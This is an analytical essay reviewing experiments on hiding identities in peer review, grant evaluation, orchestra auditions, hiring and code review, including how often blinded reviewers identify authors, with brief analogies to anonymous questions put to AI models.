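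*Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* describes a different NIH-funded experiment, in which researchers put invented names that sounded White or Black on grant applications. They reported "little to no race or gender bias" in the first round of evaluation. The article criticises them for not systematically checking whether reviewers had guessed the study's purpose. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of what blinding removes may be reviewers' knowledge of a particular applicant's reputation, which an invented name cannot convey.

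The groups that benefit from visible names differ from trial to trial: authors at middling departments in economics, famous authors and company researchers at WSDM, senior coauthors in decision research, and people from rich countries in ecology. Some of this variety may be real, because fields differ in how they confer status. But random assignment rules out confounding only in the comparison between blind and sighted reviewers. Authors were not randomly assigned to institutions, and prestige is associated with seniority, money, nationality and often better papers. Boudreau therefore warns against treating the results for particular groups as the effects of one attribute. The trials also divide their data into many subgroups, and a small subgroup can easily show a striking difference by chance.

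The gender patterns in these trials were weak. Women did slightly better under blind review in Blank's trial, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blinding had no effect on gender gaps at *Functional Ecology*. At WSDM, papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of a favourable sighted review. That result was also not statistically significant, and Tomkins and colleagues found a disadvantage for women only when they pooled it with earlier experiments. In Pleskac's trial, male first authors did slightly better under both systems, and the gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden.

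### Why blind reviewers are often harsher

Blank concluded that referees were more critical when they did not know the author, and several other trials had similar results. The oldest of these, from the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, was reported by McNutt and colleagues in 1990. They sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers, one of whom received a copy on which an assistant had retyped the title page and covered names elsewhere with opaque tape. The blind reviewers gave lower marks for originality, methods and presentation, although only the difference for methods was statistically significant. They were no more likely to advise against publication.

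A 1998 trial at the *BMJ* had the opposite result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn took an article the journal had just accepted, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were about half as high when the reviewer did not know who the authors were. For example, if 60% of reviewers who knew the authors' identities had recommended rejection, about 43% of those who did not would have.

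| Trial | Material | Average effect of hiding the names |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 1990 | 127 manuscripts | Lower marks for methods, same recommendations |
| *American Economic Review*, 1991 | About 1,500 submissions | Acceptance fell from 14.1% to 10.6% |
| *BMJ*, 1998 | One manuscript, 221 reports | Fewer recommendations to reject |
| WSDM, 2017 | 500 papers | No detectable change in average score |
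| NIH, 2021 | 1,200 applications | Scores about 0.1 point worse on a nine-point scale in the matched groups |
| *Functional Ecology*, 2023 | 1,432 reviewed papers | Lower scores and fewer invitations to revise |

One explanation is that seeing authors' names raises reviewers' scores on average. If a journal receives 100 papers, and the author's name adds 4 points to the scores of 60 and takes 1 point off the other 40, visible names raise the average by 2 points. Hiding them lowers it by 2 and closes the 5-point gap between the two groups, mostly by lowering the scores of the favoured group. This is close to what happened at the NIH, where redaction worsened White applicants' scores and left Black applicants' scores unchanged. At *Functional Ecology* too, the drop was largest for authors from rich and English-speaking countries.

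The laureate's paper fits the same pattern. If half of the reviewers had seen Smith's name and half Inoua's, about 34% would have favoured acceptance or a minor revision, compared with the 24% who did so when they saw no name. The version with no name still fared better than the one under Inoua's unknown name.

Blind reviewers may also read more carefully. A reviewer who trusts the author may assume that the laboratory did its work properly, while one who does not know who the author is has to look for evidence of this in the text. Closer reading could explain the lower marks for methods in McNutt's trial, but so could reviewers no longer giving trusted authors the benefit of the doubt, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

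A third possibility is that removing names damages the text. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the NIH applicants had written for reviewers who would know them. A leading specialist in a technique might leave out details because the name alone would reassure reviewers, and removing the name then leaves the proposal incomplete. If this were the whole explanation, scores would recover once applicants learned to write for blind reviewers. At *Functional Ecology*, however, authors prepared their manuscripts for blind review from the start, and the manuscripts without a title page still received lower scores than those with one. Lost context therefore cannot explain the harshness in general, though it may have contributed at the NIH.

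None of these explanations accounts for the *BMJ* result. That trial used only one manuscript, so its authors' names may have happened to count against them. Boudreau adds that the trials measured different things in different fields, and concludes that hiding names has no uniform effect on how strict reviewers are.

Harsher scoring overall matters less when places are scarce. A conference with room for 100 talks will accept 100 whether the average score is high or low, so authors' chances depend on how their scores compare with one another's. In the NIH trial, redaction did not raise Black scientists' scores, but it improved their position relative to White scientists. At a journal that accepts every paper above a fixed standard, lower scores mean fewer accepted papers.

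### Accuracy

To find out whether blind judgments are more accurate, researchers need a standard to compare them with. They cannot use sighted reviewers' scores, because those may be biased.

A *BMJ* trial tested reviewers with eight planted errors, including an altered statistical result, an incomplete description of how the study had assigned its participants, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Reviewers mentioned about two of the eight on average. Only a tenth found four or more, and 16% found none. Neither blinding reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports made a detectable difference, but with only 40 to 60 reviewers in each group, the trial could have missed a small improvement. Finding errors is also only part of a reviewer's job, since someone who overlooks an altered figure may still judge correctly that a study is too weak to publish.

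In other trials, editors rated the reports. In McNutt's trial, the editors did not know which reviewer had been blind. They gave the blind reports an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the others 3.1, and gave top marks to 17% of the blind reports and 6% of the others. The manuscripts' authors rated the same reports and noticed no difference. Justice and colleagues and van Rooyen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 1998 and found differences of around a tenth of a point, less than they had said would matter in practice. Even a clear improvement in editors' ratings would have shown only that editors preferred the blind reports.

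Pleskac and colleagues checked more directly by following the abstracts after the conference made its selections. Four observers attended each of the 108 accepted talks, rated it, and counted the audience and the questions. Neither the blind nor the sighted scores predicted any of these outcomes. Higher scores of both kinds went with slightly better ratings for the posters and, across all 530 submissions, a somewhat higher chance of later publication. Neither kind of score was the better predictor. The trial that CEPR described in 2025 found the same for later citations.

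Even a good score would look like a poor predictor among the talks, because only well-rated abstracts became talks. Entrance exam marks are similarly poor at predicting which admitted students will do best. Boudreau considers it unclear whether the missing relationship is real or whether the study was too small to detect it. Later publication and citations are also imperfect measures of quality, since editors who see names may prefer papers by well-known authors, and other scientists may cite them more. This would tend to make sighted scores look better than they are, yet they still did no better than the blind ones.

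This gives a limited argument for blinding. If names helped reviewers pick out good work, as the theory of statistical discrimination allows, reviewers who saw them should have predicted outcomes better than those who did not. They did not in these trials, so hiding names does not seem to reduce accuracy much. This does not show that blinding improves accuracy, and Boudreau concludes that no systematic improvement has appeared in error detection, talk quality or publication.

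The effect of an author's name is hard to see partly because reviewers disagree so much. In Pleskac's trial, the average blind and sighted scores for the same abstract correlated at about 0.54. Fewer than half of the abstracts that would have become talks under one system would also have done so under the other. Reviewers within the same system disagreed about as much, so most of the difference in selection came from who happened to read the abstract. Scores under the two systems agreed more closely for weak submissions (a correlation of about 0.45) than for strong ones (about 0.19). Boudreau takes this and other experiments as evidence that peer review is better at filtering out bad work than at ranking good work.

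Names might influence reviewers most among the strong submissions, which are hardest to tell apart by their text. Hiding names does not make reviewers agree, but averaging more reviewers' scores reduces the effect of their disagreement. At WSDM, two blind reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.38. With that correlation, what reviewers agree on would account for about 55% of the variation in the average of two scores, and about 71% in the average of four. Pleskac has suggested accepting the noise instead, by holding a lottery among the best submissions.

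## What happened when institutions began hiding names

When an orchestra puts up a screen or a conference stops telling reviewers who wrote a paper, the rule usually changes for everyone at once. Researchers then have no randomly chosen comparison group and have to compare results from before and after. This can show that the results changed, but not why. If an orchestra hires more women once it has a screen, the jury may have become fairer, music schools may have produced more female graduates in those years, or women who had expected unfair treatment may have started to apply.

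Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. If institutions switch at different times, researchers can use those that have not yet switched to estimate roughly what would have happened without the change. If the same people apply under both rules, researchers can compare each person's results under the two, so changes in who else applies matter less.

### Auditions behind a screen

Until the 1970s, the music directors of the major American orchestras chose most of the players, and most contenders were male pupils of a small group of teachers. Orchestras then began to advertise openings widely, which could raise the number of candidates from fewer than 20 to more than 100, and gave their members seats on the jury. Jurors could still recognise a favourite by sight or from a résumé, so most orchestras put candidates behind a screen. The reform grew out of a concern close to status bias,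 that a conductor's pupil had an advantage unrelated to that day's playing.

Goldin and Rouse could not measure this advantage, because the records contained little about the candidates beyond their names. A first name usually reveals a person's sex, so they studied whether the screen helped women. Eight orchestras gave them confidential lists, dating from the late 1950s to 1995, of who had played at each audition and who had advanced. The final sample covered 7,065 musicians and 588 audition rounds. They also collected player lists from the concert programmes of eleven orchestras.

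At first sight, the audition records suggest that the screen hurt women. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women advanced at a rate 4.8 percentage points below men's when players were behind a screen, and 1.2 points above it when the jury could see them. In every other kind of round, women also did worse relative to men with the screen than without it.

But the screen may have changed who auditioned. Suppose five strong women audition without a screen and two advance. With a screen, the same five audition and three advance, but fifteen weaker women also audition and only one advances. The success rate for women falls from 40% to 20%, even though the strong women's rate rises to 60%.

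Goldin and Rouse therefore followed musicians who had played both behind a screen and in view of a jury. The last column of the table below gives their estimate of how much the screen improved a woman's chances relative to a man's, adjusted for the year and the musician's earlier auditions. The standard error, in brackets, measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is compatible with no effect.

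| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen | Estimated benefit to women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% | +11.1 (6.7) |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% | −2.5 (25.1) |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% | +33.1 (18.1) |

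The screen appears to have helped women in the first and last of these rounds and hurt them in semifinals. The large sample becomes much smaller when limited to musicians who played under both conditions. In the finals, women won the job in four of 17 performances behind a screen and two of 23 in view of the jury. The estimate in the second row depends on only three preliminary rounds without a screen. The other three estimates are between 1.6 and 1.9 times their standard errors, so the evidence that the screen hurt women in semifinals is about as strong as the evidence that it helped them elsewhere.

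Goldin and Rouse found the semifinal result in every period, instrument and orchestra they checked. They guessed that juries wanted more women in the final. A semifinal usually takes place on the same day as the preliminary round and gives jurors a second hearing, so jurors might advance a woman once they were confident of her ability. They could do this only if they could see who was playing.

Comparing musicians with themselves could also overstate the screen's benefit to women if women who moved from open to blind auditions were improving faster than men who did the same. Adjusting for how often and how recently each musician had auditioned barely changed the estimates. When Goldin and Rouse combined all rounds at three orchestras that had changed their rules, the estimated benefit to women was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 3.9.

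The effect on who got the job was even harder to detect. Completely blind auditions raised a woman's chance of winning relative to a man's by about one percentage point, with a standard error slightly larger than that. Even one point would matter, because the average candidate's chance was below 3%. Using concert programmes, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen made a new player 7.5 percentage points more likely to be a woman, but this estimate was also statistically compatible with zero. Women's share of new players had risen from about 10% before 1970 to about 35%, and from these figures they calculated that the screen could explain about 30% of the rise. Their 1997 working paper had put the figure between 30% and 55%.

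### The dispute over the orchestra study

Goldin and Rouse wrote in their conclusion that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and of winning the final severalfold. Their abstract noted that some estimates had large standard errors and that one persistent effect was in the opposite direction. Newspapers and speakers repeated the figures without these caveats. By 2019 other authors had cited the paper about 1,500 times, according to Hot Air (2019), a conservative blog.

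That year the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen published a critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. Pallesen pointed out that in the raw figures men did better than women behind the screen, and that among the comparisons of the same musicians only one test was significant at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of 0.042. Someone who runs eight tests has a good chance of finding one such result by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 0.34. This is somewhat harsh, because the eight tests are really four comparisons, each done with and without adjustments, but multiplying by four still gives an unconvincing 0.17.

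Pallesen's point about the raw figures is weaker. He accepted that the screen might have drawn less skilled women to audition, in which case those figures are weak evidence of how juries treated women. Goldin and Rouse could not show directly that this had happened.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discussed the critique in May 2019. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes him calling the results "not very impressive at all". Gelman at first could not find the source of the 50% figure, then traced it to one of the paper's tables. He objected that it appeared in the conclusion without a standard error. The figure probably comes from the first row of the table above, since 28.6% is 48% more than 19.3%. The difference of 9.3 points has a standard error of about 6. But Gelman did not think the critics had uncovered anything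 secret. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) quotes him as saying that the original authors "were pretty clear about its limitations."

Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute brought the dispute to a wider audience in The Wall Street Journal that October. She also cited a randomised study from 2017 in which more than 2,000 managers in the Australian public service chose candidates from CVs. Managers were less likely to shortlist women when the candidates' sex was hidden, apparently because many senior managers were already favouring women to make up for past discrimination. The result is a good reason not to expect every blind procedure to help women, but it is not evidence of how orchestra juries behaved in the 1970s, when some conductors said openly that women played worse.

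Goldin replied in an interview with the columnist Faye Flam, in *Blind auditions help women succeed* (The Japan Times, 2019), that the disputed number came only from people who had played in both kinds of audition and applied only to certain stages. Flam added that noisy data do not prove that the screen had no effect. This is correct, but it does not make the 50% figure reliable. The estimate in the table's first row is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points for women to a gain of about 24. Goldin and Rouse's study therefore suggests that the screen may well have helped women in some rounds, but it does not establish that it did or by how much. Because the audition records are confidential, outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

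For *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (2024), Parodi, Périvier and colleagues gathered new records from 322 competitions that 13 French orchestras held between 2001 and 2021. French orchestras had also adopted screens to stop conductors and their assistants from hiring former students and acquaintances. Very few trombonists are women, while most harpists are, so the researchers asked whether juries prefer the sex that usually plays an instrument. They analysed 1,339 performances from later rounds, leaving out any round that followed one without a screen, because the earlier jury might already have favoured one sex.

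When a screen hid the players from the jury, the sex less common on an instrument did better. Parodi and colleagues think this is because a woman who keeps playing the trombone through years of discouragement is likely to be unusually good. When the jury could see the players, the more common sex did better. In their model, a woman who plays an instrument with 10% female players has about one and a half times a man's odds of advancing behind a screen, but only about half his odds in full view. For an instrument with 75% female players, her odds are about half a man's behind the screen and twice his in full view. On balanced instruments, the screen doesn't change the gap between men's and women's odds.

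An average across all instruments could therefore hide two opposite biases, which may be one reason the American study's overall effects were hard to see. The French estimate of how the screen's effect varies between instruments is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is firmer than any result in Goldin and Rouse's comparison of the same musicians with and without a screen. It assumes that musicians apply for every suitable job whether or not there is a screen, which is plausible because permanent positions are rare. Neither study measured whether screens stopped conductors from hiring their own pupils.

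### Authors who could choose to hide their names

The clearest evidence on status comes from IOP Publishing, which handles about a tenth of all submissions in the physical sciences. In November 2020 it began to encourage authors to remove their names from manuscripts. It extended the policy to groups of journals month by month, reaching 49 of its 57 journals by December 2021. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, examined 156,015 submissions from before and after the change.

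IOP did not check whether authors complied. At journals where it required anonymity, about half of the manuscripts still contained identifying details, and the company estimated that enforcing the rule everywhere would take 1,878 hours of editors' time a year. In Holst (2022), *Can offering choice to researchers reduce researcher bias?*, IOP said it also wanted to give authors a choice.

The staggered timing allowed a difference-in-differences analysis. If acceptances rise by 3 points at journals that have adopted the policy and by 1 point at journals that have not, the estimated effect of the policy is the 2-point difference. Smirnova and colleagues sorted papers by the first author's citation count, as a measure of prestige.

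| First author's citations | Change in chance of a favourable first review | Change in chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 points | +5.6 points |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 points | −4.6 points |
| More than 100 | −1.0 points (could be chance) | −2.2 points (could be chance) |

A favourable review here means anything other than a recommendation to reject. The effect on acceptance was larger, probably because editors pay most attention to the harshest report. Smirnova and colleagues also checked whether the policy affected editors' initial decisions to send papers to reviewers. Editors saw the names under both rules, so the policy should have made no difference at that stage, and the researchers found none. This makes it less likely that some other change at the journals produced the results.

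Authors hid their names on only 22% of the papers submitted under the new policy. If the whole effect came from these papers, hiding the name raised an uncited author's chance of acceptance by about 19 percentage points. Smirnova and colleagues could not rule out that reviewers also rewarded authors simply for following the journal's advice. They could match the first author to citation data for only a little over half of the submissions.

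The most cited authors were less likely than uncited authors to hide their names, but 19% of them did. The physicist Konstantin Novoselov, a Nobel laureate, submitted a paper anonymously. The middle group lost more than the top group, perhaps because the top group used the option least. Authors in the United States and Germany, who might expect their country to count in their favour, hid their names more often than authors in China and India.

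Voluntary anonymity works only while enough well-known people use it. If famous authors keep their names on and only unknown authors remove them, reviewers can guess that a nameless paper comes from somebody unknown. Smirnova and colleagues saw no sign of this, but warn that it could develop once famous authors realise how much their names help them. An intermediary that only leaders used would have the opposite problem, because a question without a name would suggest an important asker.

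Voluntary schemes can also produce misleading statistics. Twenty-five Nature journals that offered authors a choice of blind review accepted 25% of the blind papers and 44% of the others. But 4% of authors from the most prestigious institutions chose blind review, compared with 13% from the least prestigious. Because the journals had all introduced the option at the same time, nobody could separate the effect of hiding names from the differences between the two groups of authors.

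The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, sometimes shortened a proposal's list of authors to the first author and "et al." Simcoe and Waguespack (2011) found that hiding a high-status author's name this way reduced the chance of publication significantly more than hiding a low-status author's. They concluded that visible status explained up to three quarters of the difference in publication rates between high- and low-status authors. Nobody had chosen to be hidden in order to avoid bias, so this evidence is free of the self-selection that is the main weakness of voluntary schemes.

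### A conference and a telescope

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, switched all its papers from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy studied the change using 5,027 submissions in *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021). According to *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), they found that the scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch.

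Everyone at ICLR switched together, so no group kept the old system for comparison. If prestigious authors lost more than others, a general rise in reviewers' standards could not by itself explain the result, but a change in the mix of submissions could. For example, if well-known laboratories began to send more of their weaker work, their scores would have fallen even with names visible. Some reviewers may also have recognised papers they had already read online, which would make the effect of hiding names look smaller than it is.

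Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope by writing proposals, which panels of other astronomers rank. For years men's proposals succeeded more often than women's. Reid reported this gap in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014), using proposals from 2001 onward, and other researchers summarise it as a success rate of 23% for men and 19% for women. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the selection, began hiding proposers' names from reviewers in 2018. That year women succeeded slightly more often than men, 8.7% against 8.0%, for the first time in 18 years, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020).

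The reversal received a lot of attention, but a single year is weak evidence. If 500 men and 500 women had applied, each with an 8% chance of success, a gap of at least 0.7 percentage points would arise by luck about two times in three. Success rates for both sexes were also less than half their earlier averages, so the competition had changed in other ways.

According to *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (2021), Johnson and Kirk (2020) found that male reviewers ranked women's proposals lower before names were hidden but not afterward. This fits the idea that some reviewers were reacting to names. Summaries differ on how far the gender gap closed. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) says that hiding names effectively removed it, while *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a paper on the European gamma-ray telescope INTEGRAL, puts the remaining gap at 9.3%. INTEGRAL itself,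 which did not hide names, had a gap of 2% to 11%.

A 2024 companion paper on the X-ray telescope XMM-Newton, where reviewers could see names, found that men and women fared about as equally there as they did at Hubble after it began hiding names. The paper found no strong case for blinding. If selection also became more equal at other telescopes during these years, blinding may explain only part of the improvement at Hubble. The comparison cannot settle this, because the telescopes attract different proposals and may have started with different levels of bias.

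Early-career scientists seem to have gained much more than women did. The XMM-Newton paper reports that their success rate at Hubble rose from about 5% to about 30%, and that many more people won telescope time for the first time. Flam reports that researchers at lesser-known institutions also received more time, as reviewers could no longer rely on a proposer's record. These results bear more directly on status bias than anything in the orchestra studies. The sixfold rise is hard to dismiss, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it came from hiding names.

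### When the name was helping

The French public employment service ran an experiment in which hiring firms that volunteered received, at random, either ordinary CVs or CVs without names. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that anonymous CVs made these firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, who were among the people anonymity was meant to help.

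They propose two reasons. The first is that the firms chose to take part. An employer who discriminates against minorities has little reason to volunteer for a scheme that prevents it, so the participants were probably fairer than average, and some may have been giving minority candidates extra consideration. Hiding the names would have removed that advantage. The Australian managers who favoured women seem to have acted the same way, as did the orchestra juries if Goldin and Rouse's guess about semifinals is right.

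The second reason is that a name can help an employer interpret the rest of a CV. Suppose a recruiter normally takes 10 points off for a long gap in employment, but only 5 if the applicant belongs to a minority that has trouble finding work, because the gap is then weaker evidence about the person. Without names, the recruiter takes 10 points off everyone with such a gap. If minority applicants have these gaps more often than others, they lose more from anonymity, even though the recruiter treats every CV alike.

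Random assignment makes the result reliable for the firms that took part, but not for employers in general. If the result arose only because the volunteers were unusually fair, requiring every employer to use anonymous CVs could still help minority candidates, because the rule would reach firms that discriminate. If anonymity hurts mainly by removing context, a compulsory scheme would still cause some of that harm.

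For advice, the loss of context matters more than the choice of firms. An advisor who doesn't know who is asking may misread a question, as a recruiter might misread a gap in an anonymous CV. For example, a question about moving troops near a border means something different from a defence minister than from a historian. The French experiment did not test advisors, but it shows that removing a name can make the remaining information misleading as well as incomplete.

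## How often hidden identities are worked out

Blinding fails when the reviewer or other blinded party works out who the hidden person is. The identification rate is the share of cases in which this happens. Researchers have calculated it as a share of reviewers, reviews, guesses or papers, and these figures can differ widely for the same set of reviews.

Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, collected guesses from reviewers at three 2016 software conferences, ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI. The review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew who at least one author was and, if so, to give the name. At OOPSLA, only 191 of the 636 reviews included a name, and 85.3% of those were right, so 25.6% of all reviews named an author correctly. For half of the 196 papers, at least one reviewer named an author correctly. Across the three conferences,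 74% to 90% of reviews contained no correct guess.

The table below gives rates for all blind reviews or reviewers, including those who offered no name. Its last column gives the share of offered names that were right. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) collects most of the older figures. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) summarises those from the *Functional Ecology* trial. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) covers ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues) gives the figures for Google, where engineers review each other's code.

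| Setting | Share of what | Correctly identified | Offered names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six psychology journals, 1984 | 146 reviewers | 35.6% | – |
| *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 1990 | Blinded reviewers | 27% | – |
| *American Economic Review*, 1991 | Referees' survey answers on blind papers | 45.6% | 90% |
| *American Journal of Public Health*, 1991 | Reviews | About 39% (author or institution) | 84% |
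| *BMJ*, 1998 | 90 blinded reviewers | 26% | – |
| ASE, 2016 | 1,029 reviews | 9.8% | 72% |
| OOPSLA, 2016 | 636 reviews | 25.6% | 85% |
| PLDI, 2016 | 1,154 reviews | 19.1% | 74% |
| NIH grant applications, 2021 | 3,580 reviews of redacted copies | 21.6% | 78% |
| *Functional Ecology*, 2023 | Blinded reviewers | About 54% | 90% |
| ITCS, 2023 | 451 reviews | 24% said they knew, 19% had a reasonable guess | Not checked |
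| Google, ordinary reviews | 4,230 reviews | 76.6% | 97% |
| Google, reviews assigned at random | 526 reviews | 4.6% | 92% |

Accounts of McNutt and colleagues' 1990 trial differ on what the 27% figure means. Boudreau describes it as the share of reviewers who identified the authors. Largent and Snodgrass say that 27% knew the institution and 24% knew the authors' names. The ITCS figures are the least comparable because nobody checked whether the reviewers were right.

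Reviewers who offered a name were right 72% to 97% of the time, depending on the study. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the question. Google's engineers gave a name only if they were at least somewhat certain, whereas the software conferences urged reviewers to guess whenever they thought they knew. People who answer only when they are fairly sure will be right more often, but they will also leave out hunches that might have influenced them.

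### Why careful editing is not enough

Some identifications result from mistakes that editors can prevent. At the six psychology journals, staff sometimes forgot to remove the title page, and authors wrote phrases such as "in our earlier work". When the researchers left out such cases, the identification rate fell from 35.6% to 25.7%. In the 1990 trial, editorial errors caused 23% of the blinding failures, mostly before staff began checking tables and figures systematically.

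Even thorough editing leaves many authors recognisable. In the NIH experiment, staff spent two to eight hours removing identifying details from each grant application, and a checker spent another two to four hours. Reviewers still named the applicant correctly in more than a fifth of reviews. When ASE asked reviewers how they had guessed, they cited the paper's topic 75 times, an obvious reference to earlier work, data or code 31 times, a draft they had already seen 21 times, and a talk three times. Editors can delete references, but they can't remove the topic without making the paper useless to reviewers.

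The best-qualified reviewers are the most likely to identify authors despite blinding. Le Goues and colleagues report that experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were no more likely to guess correctly. The exception was PLDI, where outsiders were right less often. Experts there offered a name in 33.7% of their reviews, and 74.2% of those names were right, so they identified an author in about 25% of their reviews. Reviewers who called themselves informed outsiders did so in about 10%. A journal could improve its blinding by choosing less expert reviewers, but it would get worse reviews.

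Blinding also seems to work least well for well-known people. In the *American Economic Review* trial, referees who said they could identify the author were especially likely to be right when the author was well known. Nakamura and colleagues found that reviewers correctly identified 26.6% of randomly chosen White applicants, but about 19% of the Black applicants and of the White applicants matched to them. The randomly chosen group contained fewer than half as many early-career scientists. Prominent people may therefore keep some of the advantage that blinding is meant to remove.

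Reviewers can also guess a trait without knowing the name. When NIH applicants' names were visible, reviewers correctly guessed the race of 93% of White applicants and 58% of Black applicants. With the names removed, these figures fell to 87% and 28%. The great majority of NIH applicants are not Black, so "White" is usually a safe guess, and reviewers wrongly took most of the Black applicants to be White. An advisor who does not know who is asking may likewise assume a typical asker, and would be wrong if the asker is a president.

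PLDI accepted papers more often when reviewers had guessed at the authors, even if the guesses were wrong. It accepted 6.8% of the papers whose authors nobody tried to guess, 22.3% of those with at least one correct guess, and 25% of those for which every guess was wrong. Reviewers may have been more willing to put a familiar name to work they already liked. Believing that a paper came from a well-known researcher may also have improved their opinion of it, even if they were mistaken. These figures cannot separate the two explanations. At ASE, guessing had no clear relationship with acceptance.

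When blinded reviewers recognise authors, trials understate the influence of names. If seeing a name adds 4 points to a score, and a quarter of the blinded reviewers recognise the author and add the same 4 points, the sighted group will score only 3 points higher than the blinded group. In the *BMJ* trial, the gap in recommendations to reject widened when the researchers excluded blinded reviewers who had identified the authors. But excluding reviewers after random assignment can itself introduce bias, because those who recognise an author may differ from those who do not.

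### Several reviewers and one author

A paper usually has several reviewers, and any of them might identify the author. If each of three reviewers independently identifies the author 25% of the time, the chance that none of them does is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. At least one reviewer would then identify the author about 58% of the time.

At the software conferences, fewer papers had a correctly guessed author than would be expected if reviewers recognised authors independently. OOPSLA papers had an average of 3.2 reviews, and reviewers identified authors at a rate of 25.6%. If those guesses had been independent, about 62% of papers would have had at least one correct guess, but only 50% did. The same calculation predicts 57% for PLDI, where the actual figure was 44%, and 27% for ASE, where it was 25%. Papers did not all receive the same number of reviews, which may explain a little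 of the gap, but the main reason is probably that correct guesses cluster on a few easily recognised papers. At PLDI, 13% of the papers attracted three or more guesses and accounted for 40% of all guesses.

Most papers are therefore better protected than an average rate suggests, and a few are hardly protected at all. The same may be true of questions. If a leader sends an anonymous question to three AI models, wording that identifies the leader to one will probably identify them to the others. Asking more models would then add less risk than the 58% figure implies.

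### The candidate pool at Google

The highest and lowest rates in the table come from the same experiment. Before an engineer can change Google's shared code, a colleague has to approve the change. The author usually chooses the reviewer, most often a teammate. In early 2019 Murphy-Hill and colleagues built a browser extension that removed the author's username from the review tool and related emails. They invited 1,650 engineers, and 439 volunteered. About a quarter of these were randomly assigned to continue seeing names. In the anonymous group, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews. After approving a change, each reviewer said how certain they were of the author's identity and, unless they were uncertain, entered the username they had guessed.

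Google also requires a certified reviewer to approve code when the engineer who wrote it has not yet shown that they know the company's standards for that programming language. The system picks the reviewer at random from a queue, which contains hundreds of engineers for popular languages. The reviewer and the author usually do not know each other.

In ordinary reviews, the reviewer named the author correctly 76.6% of the time, was uncertain 21.3% of the time, and was wrong 2.1% of the time. In the randomly assigned reviews, the reviewer was correct 4.6% of the time and uncertain 95.1% of the time. The extension hid the same information in both cases, but the candidate pool, meaning the people the reviewer thought might have written the code, was different. In an ordinary review it was often a handful of teammates, while in a randomly assigned one it could include almost anyone in the company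 who used the language and was not yet certified.

A clue reveals more when there are few possible authors. A clue that rules out nine candidates in ten leaves one person in a team of ten, but 100 people in a group of 1,000. At Google, 53% of the reasons reviewers gave for knowing the author were about which part of the code had changed or what kind of change it was. Some reviewers inferred from the approval rules that if a change did not need approval from one of the code's owners, the author had to be an owner, which narrowed the pool. Another 24% of the reasons were conversations, often because the author had contacted the reviewer about the change.

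Nobody randomly assigned changes to the two kinds of review, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pool size. Teammates also know more about each candidate because they hear at meetings who is working on what. Still, the 72-percentage-point gap is far larger than the ten points the psychology journals could have gained by avoiding obvious mistakes. An institution that wants to hide someone's identity will probably achieve more by enlarging the pool than by editing the text more carefully.

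Only about 200 people in the world are heads of government, and a question about using a particular country's army may narrow the possible askers to one. Millions of people might ask how Venezuelans would react to a foreign raid, so the wording can make the number of possible askers large or tiny, even on the same subject.

### Preprints and machine attribution

Authors can also reveal their identity by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that goes online before reviewers have finished with it. According to Shah, authors posted a little over half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, on the preprint server arXiv. For 21% of those, or roughly one submission in ten overall, at least one reviewer had seen the preprint. In another study, more than a third of reviewers at two leading conferences searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Largent and Snodgrass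 describe a 2011 experiment in which people who had details such as a manuscript's title and abstract found the working paper online in about half a minute. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found that, among about 5,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, posting a preprint before or during review went with a higher acceptance rate for well-known authors and a somewhat lower one for little-known authors. This is only a correlation, since authors choose which papers to post and may choose their best.

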